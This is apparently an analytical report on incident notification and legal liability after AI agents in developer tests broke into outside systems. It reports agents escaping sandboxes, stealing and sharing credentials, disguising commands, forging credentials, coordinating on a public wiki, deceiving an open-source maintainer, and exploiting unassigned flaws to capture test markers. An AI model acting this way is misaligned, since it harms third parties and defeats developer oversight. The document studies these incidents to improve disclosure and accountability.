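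An outside partner may have repeated the same mistake with other customers. Irregular tests models for several developers, and OpenAI has reported an incident involving Irregular and considers it separate from the July attack. A developer that finds a fault in a partner's environment should ask which other companies used that setup, and when, so that those companies can search their own runs before the logs expire.

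## Notifying the owners of affected services and accounts

Once investigators know whom the model affected, the developer has to notify everyone affected, and a single break-in can require several notices. OpenAI's agents stored stolen files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account at Organization 1. Each affected party needed different information from OpenAI, because Organization 1 had to search its logs, the account's owner had to replace a password, and Hugging Face had to disable the stolen credentials.

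### Four recipients

| Recipient | What they can do | What they need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Service owner | Search the service's logs, disable credentials and look for other affected accounts | Times, network addresses, account names and the commands the model sent |
| Account holder | Replace a password everywhere they used it and identify files that are not theirs | Which credential the model used, where it found it and what it did in the account |
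| People whose data the model read | Watch for misuse of their information | Which information the model read and who still has copies |
| Maker of a flawed product | Fix the flaw for every customer | The affected version and enough detail to reproduce the flaw |

The service owner and the account holder are easy to confuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), Modal said the flaw the agents exploited was in a customer's code. Modal could identify the customer and save the logs, but the customer had to fix the code.

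In its July update, OpenAI promised to keep notifying "service owners directly" and did not mention account holders. It makes sense to contact account holders through the service owner, because the developer may know only a user name while the owner has a working email address for them. But the owner may see little reason to write to a customer who leaked their own password. The developer should therefore give the owner a letter for the account holder, ask the owner to confirm sending it, and look for another way to reach the person if no confirmation comes.

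Account holders also need to be notified because they may be suspected of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators found the storage account at Organization 1 before they knew who the attacker was, and they could easily have suspected its owner. A written statement from OpenAI that its agents had used the account would protect the owner if the service suspended the account or the police asked about it.

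The service owner is usually the right party to warn people whose data the model read. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it would contact affected partners and customers itself. If the developer tried to identify the affected people, its staff would have to read more of the private data the model copied. The developer can instead give the service owner the record numbers or a list of the files, and the owner can match them to names.

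### Why the first notice should come early

Developers are tempted to finish investigating before they tell anyone. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that this was why the company delayed notification in the Medicare case. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

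OpenAI's contact with Hugging Face is the best argument for notifying owners before the breach can be explained. OpenAI first wrote on 17 July as a worried customer. The two companies connected their investigations only on 20 July, when OpenAI got in touch about stolen Hugging Face credentials (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The second message was useful even though OpenAI could not yet explain how its agents had obtained the credentials, because Hugging Face held evidence that OpenAI needed to work that out.

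Early notice also saves evidence. Many services delete their logs after a few weeks, so an owner who hears about the breach after three months may no longer be able to check what the developer reports. Meanwhile, anyone else who finds the stolen credentials can still use them.

A mistaken notice sends a security team looking for a nonexistent intruder, and a developer that corrects itself repeatedly may lose the owner's trust. Lawyers may also worry about admitting something that later proves wrong. The developer can meet most of these objections by reporting only what it has observed and stating what it does not know. It should also separate the credentials the model certainly copied from those it may have copied, because the owner needs to know how strong the evidence is before doing something as disruptive as replacing a signing key.

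The developer should send the first notice once it can match a trace to an owner and has good reason to think its model used, copied or changed something of theirs. It does not need to know why the model did it or whether the damage was serious. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI has adopted a similar rule. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident and work out the rest with them.

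### An illustrative first notice

The following notice is invented. It is addressed to a service owner, with a separate letter for the account holder.

> Subject: Our AI model entered an account on your service. Please disable two credentials today.
>
> During a test, an AI model that we operate logged in to a customer's account on your service without permission. We did not instruct it to do this. We stopped the model at 09:40 UTC on 5 March and are still investigating.
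>
> Times: The first login was at 14:12 UTC on 3 March. The last activity we know of was at 02:55 UTC on 4 March.
>
> Account: "maple-archive". Please forward the attached letter to its owner and tell us when you have done so.
>
> Activity: The model read 14 files and uploaded three. We have found no deletions in our records, which cover the whole period.
>
> Indicators of compromise: Connections came from 203.0.113.24. The attachment lists the names and hashes of the three uploaded files. Please save copies before you delete them.
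>
> Credentials to replace: The model logged in with the account's password, which it found on a public website. It also copied an access key ending in 7Q4 from one of the files.
>
> Data we still hold: Our test records contain copies of the 14 files. Three investigators can open them. We will not train any model on them, and we will agree a deletion date with you.
>
> What we do not know: We do not know whether the model used the access key, or whether anyone else has the password.
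>
> Contact: Our incident lead is available at any hour. Please call the main number on our website and quote case 0305, so you can check that this message is genuine. We will write again by 12:00 UTC on 6 March, even if we have learned nothing new.

The subject line states that a break-in has happened and what to do about it, because someone with a crowded inbox may read nothing else. The notice identifies the access key by its last characters, because emailing the whole key would expose it again.

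The notice should also cover the data the developer has retained, which is easy to forget. A developer's transcripts include the replies the model received, as The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* explains. Claude read several hundred rows from a company's production database, so Anthropic's records probably contain some or all of them. The developer may have to keep such data as evidence, but it should tell the owner who can open it and that it will not be used to train the next model.

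The developer should invite the recipient to check that the notice is genuine, because a message from an unknown sender about a rogue AI and an urgent password change looks very much like phishing. The recipient can look up the developer's phone number independently, which is safer than trusting a number or link in the message.

### Telling JFrog about its software

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone privately tells a software maker about a flaw so that it can prepare a fix, is a separate duty from notifying affected owners. Its purpose is to protect everyone who uses the product, including people the model never targeted. The maker needs to be able to reproduce the flaw but usually does not need to know whom the model attacked.

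OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, the day after responders recognised the compromise. After the attack on Hugging Face, it reported the further flaws described in its technical report, then helped JFrog reproduce them and check the fixes. One of these flaws is now in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws, so other Artifactory customers can check whether they have installed the fix.

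Researchers often give a software maker up to 90 days before they publish a flaw. Victims of a break-in should not have to wait until the flaw is fixed to hear about it, so the AI developer has to tell them what happened without showing other attackers how to exploit the flaw. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI referred only to third-party software and said that it was working with the vendor on a patch. A week later, it named the software as JFrog's Artifactory. By the time Fortune (2026) reported on that update, JFrog had confirmed that it had fixed the flaw.

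This order was sensible because Hugging Face could replace its own credentials without knowing the name of OpenAI's package software. But if a victim runs the same flawed product, the developer should immediately and privately tell the victim about the flaw and suggest a temporary protection, such as taking the product offline.

### How long the developers took

The time between a break-in and the first notice depends on how quickly the developer discovers what its model did and how quickly it then decides to tell someone. Discovery depends mostly on monitoring, and the decision depends on the developer's procedures and willingness to disclose.

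| Affected owner | Break-in | Developer identified it | First notice | Time from identification to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | from 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | Same day |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April | 24 July | 27 July | 3 days |
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | by 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face nine days after OpenAI's agents first obtained Hugging Face's secrets, but within a day of the alert that led to the discovery of the breach. Hugging Face was easy to reach because it had announced the break-in to its systems and was already investigating. OpenAI also had an urgent question for the company.

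Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and contacted the affected organisations the following Monday. Three days is fairly quick for a company that also had to establish whose systems the models had entered. But one company went another weekend without knowing that its infrastructure credentials had been stolen. Attackers work at weekends, so a developer that finds working credentials in a transcript on a Friday should call the owner that day.

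Anthropic could not reach the third organisation on the Monday and was still trying when it published its account on 30 July. It did not name the organisation, so other attackers could not learn from the account where to look. When emails go unanswered, a developer can telephone the company, or ask its hosting provider or the national computer emergency response team (which coordinates responses to security incidents) to pass on a message.

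### The Medicare email

The Medicare case had the longest delay and is the best documented from the affected owner's side. The OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public medical spending. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent's task was to research spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent entered a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

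Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembles a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. It dates the break-in to around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a review of past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 am on 10 September.

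OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems about a "security vulnerability". It explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The email contained much of what a first notice needs, but OpenAI had presented a break-in as a vulnerability report and sent it through the channel for such reports. Staff found it nearly 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they first tested whether the vulnerability was real, and confirmed it on 15 September. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, received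 an alert the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email.

Services Australia contributed to this part of the delay, and a government agency should probably read its security inbox more than once a day. But it has a security operations centre that works around the clock. If OpenAI had phoned the centre and said that its model had broken in, the agency could have started investigating that morning.

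At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI's staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to tell. That was reasonable for getting the server repaired, but they should also have told senior officials, who had to decide whether other agencies were at risk. OpenAI had access to such officials. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

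OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's account of the October hearing lists credentials among the things the model consulted. The newspaper may have summarised loosely, or OpenAI may have learned more after September. The difference matters to Services Australia because the agency may not replace its passwords if it believes nobody took them. A developer that changes such a finding should send a correction directly to the owner and say which action it now recommends.

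Kwon called the response "not good enough" and apologised. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. This makes the 29 days harder to excuse, since the agency had no other likely source of a warning. But OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs at the time, and has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so some owners may still hear about events that are almost a year old.

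OpenAI's next notice to an Australian government was much faster. According to KBC, the company alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, about a week before the hearing. Kwon credited real-time monitoring, which raises an alarm when a model in training interacts with the internet in a way it should not. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner".

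The government's review has added little to the public record of what went wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it released 18 recommendations on 10 November without the findings behind them. Services Australia has permanently switched off the portal and is moving its public data elsewhere. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both developers acknowledged notification is currently at their discretion.

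### What experiments found about channel and sender

Security researchers have faced the same problem for years, because internet scans turn up thousands of insecure systems whose owners they do not know. Several teams have sent warnings to some owners, withheld them from a control group and compared how many in each group secured their systems.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) tested notifications to thousands of network operators about exposed industrial control systems, gaps in firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood other systems with traffic. The study varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, ahead of messages passed through national response teams. Even so, most recipients did nothing, and reminders did not help.

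The main difficulty can be reaching the owners. In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) studied more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and sent 35,832 reports. Only 2,064 reports, or 5.8 percent, reached their recipients. About 40 percent of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, which implies that around 2 percent of all reports led to a repair. After a month, 74.5 percent of the web applications remained vulnerable.

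The team tried again with more than 24,000 domains in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018). Spam filters stopped some emails, and some recipients did not trust the ones that arrived. The team also tried telephone calls and social media, but neither looked clearly more promising than email for a large campaign.

The evidence is mixed on whether it matters who sends the notification. Çetin, Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, reported infected websites under the identities of a private individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. The reports increased cleanup, but the researchers found no evidence that reports from a more reputable sender worked better.

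Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) found a different result in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*. They wrote to the owners of 4,754 websites that had a data-protection fault. Of the owners who received a letter from a legal research group about their legal obligations, 76.3 percent fixed the fault. Of those who received an email from computer scientists describing it as a privacy issue, 33.9 percent did, compared with 9.2 percent of owners who received nothing. The letters and emails differed in sender, medium and argument, so the comparison does not show how much the sender's identity contributed.

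These studies mostly concern bulk reports from strangers about weaknesses that had not necessarily been exploited. A notice from a well-known company about a specific break-in should get more attention. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) supports this, using 760,935 website hijackings that Google had detected. Sites whose operators received direct messages were more than 50 percent more likely to be cleaned up, and their infections were at least 62 percent shorter. The study was not randomised, and owners who had registered with Google for such messages may have been more attentive anyway.

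*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) has the most useful result for notifying account holders. It studied infected home devices among 220 customers of an internet provider. When the provider restricted their connections and displayed instructions, customers removed 92 percent of the infections within 14 days. Emails alone had no observable effect.

A service owner can disable a stolen password and require a new one at the next login, so the developer should ask it to do this instead of relying on the account holder to read an email. There are few enough service owners for the developer to telephone each one, follow up with a detailed email and keep trying until a person replies. The developer should count a notice as delivered only when someone has acknowledged it, because people can't act on an email they haven't read.

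### Failed attempts

OpenAI's agents probed several US government websites, as the Associated Press reported in September. An agent can probe a site for weaknesses without getting in. A developer might then think there is no one to notify, since nobody lost any data.

The owner of a government site may want to be told even about an attempt that appears to have failed. Its security staff could find the activity in their logs and spend weeks investigating whether a foreign intelligence service was behind it. A short notice with times and addresses would let them close that investigation and check whether the attempt really failed, which the developer can judge only from its own side of the connection.

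The Medicare case gives another reason to notify owners. Before the agent broke into the statistics portal, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If monitoring had caught that attempt in time and OpenAI had told the institute, officials could have warned other agencies with similar data that an agent was looking for it.

Notifying the owner of every system a model contacts would be excessive. One Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets, and strangers scan computers on the internet all the time. Thousands of emails about harmless requests would distract from the serious cases. The developer could instead publish the addresses the scans came from and the times they ran, so that anyone can search their logs. It should notify an organisation individually if the model tried a password or attempted to exploit a flaw there, even if the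 attempt failed.

### Passwords that were already public

Many of the credentials in the July attack were exposed on the internet before any agent found them. The developer still has reason to notify the holders, because they do not know about the exposure and the agents made it worse by sharing 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on their message board. This is true even though the developer did not cause the original exposure and could argue that the holders should have been more careful.

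The developer should report every working credential its model found, even if the model never used it. The service can then disable them all from a single list, without first identifying each person. The list should also include anything the model saw that looks like a password but did not try, marked as untested. The developer's staff should not test these passwords, because logging in without the holder's permission would be another unauthorised entry.

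### A person whom an agent deceived

An AI model doesn't need to break into a system if it can persuade someone with legitimate access to help. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent deceived an open-source maintainer, who decides which changes go into a freely available program. A search for stolen credentials or unusual logins would miss a case like this because the person who acts has permission to do so.

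The maintainer still needs a notice, and probably a fuller one than a company needs when its server has blocked a few requests. The notice should identify the other party as an AI agent in a test, list the accounts the agent used and include the complete exchange. The maintainer can then recheck anything they did because of the exchange, such as accepting a change to the program or giving someone information. If a change reached the program, its users may need a warning too.

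When deciding whom to notify, the developer should also ask whether anyone made a decision that they would want to reconsider if they knew who had been writing to them, because a purely technical threshold would leave that person out. The notice may embarrass them, so it should make clear that the fault lies with the test, and the developer should not publish their name without permission.

### When a partner ran the test

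The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in environments supplied by Irregular, so each company held part of the evidence and either could have assumed the other would contact the victims. Anthropic was right to send the notices, because its model had entered the systems and it had the transcripts that showed how. Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

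Anthropic says it notified Irregular on Monday 27 July, the same day as the others. A developer should tell the partner on the day it finds the fault, so that the partner can shut down the environment and preserve network records that the developer lacks.

When the developer was not involved in the test, the organisation operating the agents should send the first notice, because it has the records and can answer questions the same day. In the Epoch AI case, Google had trained the model but Trajectory Labs was operating the agents, so only Trajectory Labs could have known what they were doing. The same applies to the UK AI Security Institute, whose own monitoring detected the unusual activity in its tests. The developer should help interpret the model's behaviour and check whether its own tests have affected the same owner.

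A contract can specify before a test begins who sends the notice, how soon, and who takes over if that party fails to act. The two organisations should send one agreed notice if they can do so without delay, because an owner who receives two notices with different times and addresses has to work out which is right before searching the logs.

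## Legal duties to report, and liability

Unless a contract requires it, a developer may have no legal duty to warn the owner of a system its model entered. The new AI laws require developers to report certain incidents to governments, and data-breach laws mostly bind the organisation that held the data. The table shows how five rules apply to the July intrusion, with the developer's deadlines counted from 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations.

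| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger and deadline | Applied to the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Only the clause on deceiving the developer might apply; report due 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same definition: 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; report would have been due 23 July |
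| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of the model, to the European Commission's AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days from learning of the model's involvement | Probably covers GPT-5.6 Sol, disputed for the prototype; report due 25 July |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisation responsible for the personal data, to a data-protection authority | Personal-data breach: 72 hours from becoming aware, unless risk to people is unlikely | Binds Hugging Face for the data it held, but not OpenAI |
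| US rule under CIRCIA (not final) | Critical-infrastructure company that suffers the incident, to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA | Substantial cyber incident: 72 hours from reasonable belief | Could bind Hugging Face, and OpenAI for the attack on its own systems |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

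- someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

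The July intrusion exposed credentials and private data, but none of the first three clauses covers such exposure. Nobody has reported an injury, and the repairs Hugging Face described amount to far less than a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth clause comes closer to applying. The July agents sometimes disguised their commands, and they forged credentials for OpenAI's own software service. OpenAI designed the ExploitGym runs to elicit attacks on assigned targets, so it could hardly describe them as a test of whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents joined an attack, which is some evidence that it did. A lawyer could reply that the disguises were minor and that the agents were only trying to get test answers. Reporting would be safer, but a developer that did not report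 would have a reasonable defence.

Even if the fourth clause applies, it applies because of what the agents did to OpenAI, not because of the harm to Hugging Face. By the same logic, Anthropic would have to report Claude Opus 4.7's break-in only if the model had also deceived Anthropic. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argued after the July breach that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. SB 53 predates the breach but has a similar weakness, because it was written mainly for catastrophes and leaves out ordinary break-ins. Making unauthorised access to another organisation's systems a trigger for reporting would close most of the gap.

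Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which could also alert the state to such an incident. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation if one of them fails to report, breaks its framework or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report critical incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

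New York copied California's four-part definition, so the same intrusions fall outside its law. Its deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), that period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot gain time by postponing its formal conclusion. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims cannot sue under the act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

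Both states put the duty to report on whoever trained the model. In the Epoch AI case, any report would have to come from Google, which was not involved in Trajectory Labs' test and might not know about it.

A report would not necessarily help the victim either. Developers must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but they do not have to name the organisation their model entered. The state offices may pass reports to other government bodies, but neither law requires them to contact victims. CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain the California reports through records requests, and that the copies officials share with legislators may omit trade secrets. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, but it also prevents victims from learning from the state that they have been attacked.

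### The European five-day deadline

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Specific deadlines are instead in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

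Signatories must report their model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, in a serious cybersecurity breach within five, in a death within 10 and in other serious harm within 15. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks, even if nobody is hurt and no model weights are stolen, so it fits the July intrusion far better than the American definitions do.

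What counts as a serious incident is still open to argument. The Code uses the AI Act's definition, which covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The definition does not mention cyberattacks, so a developer could argue that a break-in causing none of these harms is not a serious incident, even though the Code lists cyberattacks. Exposing personal data might count, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* observed that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting open.

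The first report has to give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the known chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, how the developer responded, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. If the developer lacks some of this information, it says so in the report. The first report does not have to explain the cause, so a developer that knows its model broke in can file it while still working out how. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

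Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them of their incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI made its announcement a day after the discovery, so it informed the Commission well within five days. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and published them on 30 July, one day after a five-day deadline would have passed. It may have informed the Commission in time, but the officials' statement does not establish this. An informal briefing also might not contain everything the Code requires.

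The larger dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their developer places them on the market. This exclusion seems to cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, but the Commission has a firmer basis for acting on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. SB 53 does not raise the same question because it covers internal use.

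A Commission official told the press that the rules do not apply during testing, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal specialists disagree, although the testing exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exception does not fit an escape well, because the act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The official's interpretation would make the law more useful, but a court could well reject it for the prototype, because it depends on the effects of an incident, whereas the text refers to how the developer was using the model.

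OpenAI has filed at least one report with the Commission, about a different case. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) cites four researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed receiving OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time.

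### Who must report a data breach

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires the controller to report a breach. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. If the breach puts people at high risk, the controller must also tell them. A company that stores the data for a controller must tell that controller. California's breach law is similar in that a business that owns the data notifies the people concerned, and a business that keeps it for someone else notifies the owner.

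In July, Hugging Face had these duties. The agents read records tied to searches on its dataset server, and such records are personal data if someone can link them to an identifiable person. Hugging Face cut the agents' access on 13 July. If it knew by then that personal data was involved, its 72 hours to report would have ended on 16 July, the day it disclosed the breach publicly. It would not have had to report the breach if it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Many of the stolen credentials belonged to services rather than people, and breach laws that protect personal data may not cover them.

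OpenAI was neither the controller of Hugging Face's data nor a company storing it on the controller's behalf. The GDPR could still impose duties on a developer. If an agent exposes personal data from the developer's own systems, the developer must report it. A developer that keeps copies of someone else's personal data in its transcripts arguably becomes the controller of those copies. Article 14 would then normally require it to inform the people concerned within a month, unless that took disproportionate effort. Neither duty includes telling the owner of the service the model took the data from.

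The planned US federal rule would also place the duty to report first on the victim. It would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still pending on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027. It would apply to most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology.

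The duty to report would fall on a company that experiences a substantial incident. OpenAI might qualify, because the July agents also attacked its own systems. Its report would then be about the damage to its own systems, though a good account would also have to mention Hugging Face.

According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, publicly traded companies must also disclose a cyber incident to the US securities regulator within four days of determining that it is material, meaning important to investors. If a model breaches such a company's systems, the company may depend on the developer for the facts it needs to decide whether the incident is material.

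### What could oblige a developer to warn the owner

None of these rules requires a developer to notify a third-party owner merely because its model broke in. Any such duty would come from a contract or general law.

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two companies already had a contract, but many affected owners have no agreement with the developer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers, evaluation firms and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that starts in the supplier's environment and reaches theirs. It recommends asking the same about suppliers' arrangements that the company is not a party to. Such clauses would help businesses that already deal with AI suppliers but would do little for the owner of a small website that an agent happened to find.

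American courts recognise a general duty to take reasonable care after creating a danger, even innocently, and that care may include warning those at risk. But the rule is usually stated in terms of physical harm. A stolen password normally threatens money, privacy or business operations, so an owner could not rely on a court to extend the duty to those harms. A developer still has a strong practical reason to give notice, because a later negligence claim could include losses that a prompt warning would have prevented.

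### Whether the intrusion was a crime

In August, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking law, and how the case differed from the Morris worm. He also suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a worm, a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and made many of them unusable. He had not meant to cause that damage. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended to access the computers without authorisation, not that he intended to cause damage.

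Morris's case differs from OpenAI's mainly in that he wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from them. A reader replying to Schneier made much the same point, adding that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness and that the CFAA was not meant for this situation.

One section of the CFAA punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) see this as a way to prosecute someone who runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks, which they argue could be reckless. But recklessness in that section applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

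Their other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limitation. The court allowed a claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. Porsche deliberately sent the update, so it intended the access though not the damage, whereas OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face.

Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* considers whether the model's own intent could be enough to convict OpenAI. The agents were plainly trying to enter Hugging Face's systems, and the article cites a proposal by the legal scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay to judge a system's intent by how it functions. But no court can imprison a model, and a company normally commits a crime through the people who work for it. A court would have to attribute the model's purpose to OpenAI even though its employees had a different one. The article concludes that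 OpenAI has a very good case against criminal responsibility. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, calls the intrusion a likely federal crime with "no obvious defendant".

A prosecutor's best evidence would be that OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents were breaking out of their assigned environment, and the tests continued. This might persuade a jury that the company consciously accepted a risk, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face or knew that they were doing so.

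Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record. The CFAA does not require malice, so a person who breaks into a server out of curiosity can violate it. Delangue's view may influence whether prosecutors want to bring a case, but it does not determine whether a crime took place.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases involving AI, including the use of agents to take data for a later unlawful purpose. The order does not change the elements of the offence. The July agents were looking for test answers, so it is difficult to identify a later unlawful purpose.

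In June, a federal appeals court heard *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which concerns an AI agent that acts on Amazon's site at users' request (discussed in Kerr 2026, *AI Agents and the CFAA*). A ruling could soon help settle whose permission an agent needs, but is less likely to settle whose intent counts when nobody asked the agent to enter a system.

### Negligence and the cost of the cleanup

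Victims can also sue under the CFAA, and the money they spend on investigation and repair counts towards the minimum loss, which is usually $5,000. Hugging Face would easily exceed that amount, but it would still have to show that OpenAI violated the statute, so the problem of intent would also arise in a civil suit.

Negligence is a more promising claim because it does not require intent. A victim would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss for which the law allows compensation.

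There is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen some of the danger. The May 2026 paper introducing ExploitGym, which had OpenAI researchers among its 16 authors, documented agents attacking weaknesses outside their assignment, according to the blogger seldo in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the test's hidden markers, but only 120 counted because it had obtained the other 90 through flaws other than the assigned ones. Those attacks took place within the exercise, so they did not predict a break-in at a particular company. Together with the internet access that staff noticed in May and the port sweep in June, however, they make an escape hard to call unforeseeable.

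OpenAI could answer that removing safeguards is normal when testing a model's maximum ability, and that it used a sandbox and notified Hugging Face quickly. A court would probably look more closely at the company's failure to apply its existing monitoring of the models' reasoning to these tests, and its decision to restart the tests within two days of repairing a service that agents had taken over.

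Hugging Face may find it harder to obtain compensation than to prove that OpenAI was careless. Many US states restrict negligence claims for financial losses without physical injury or property damage. Whether that restriction covers the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials would depend on the state and the contract between the parties. To reduce its share of the blame, OpenAI could also point to the flaws in Hugging Face's own systems.

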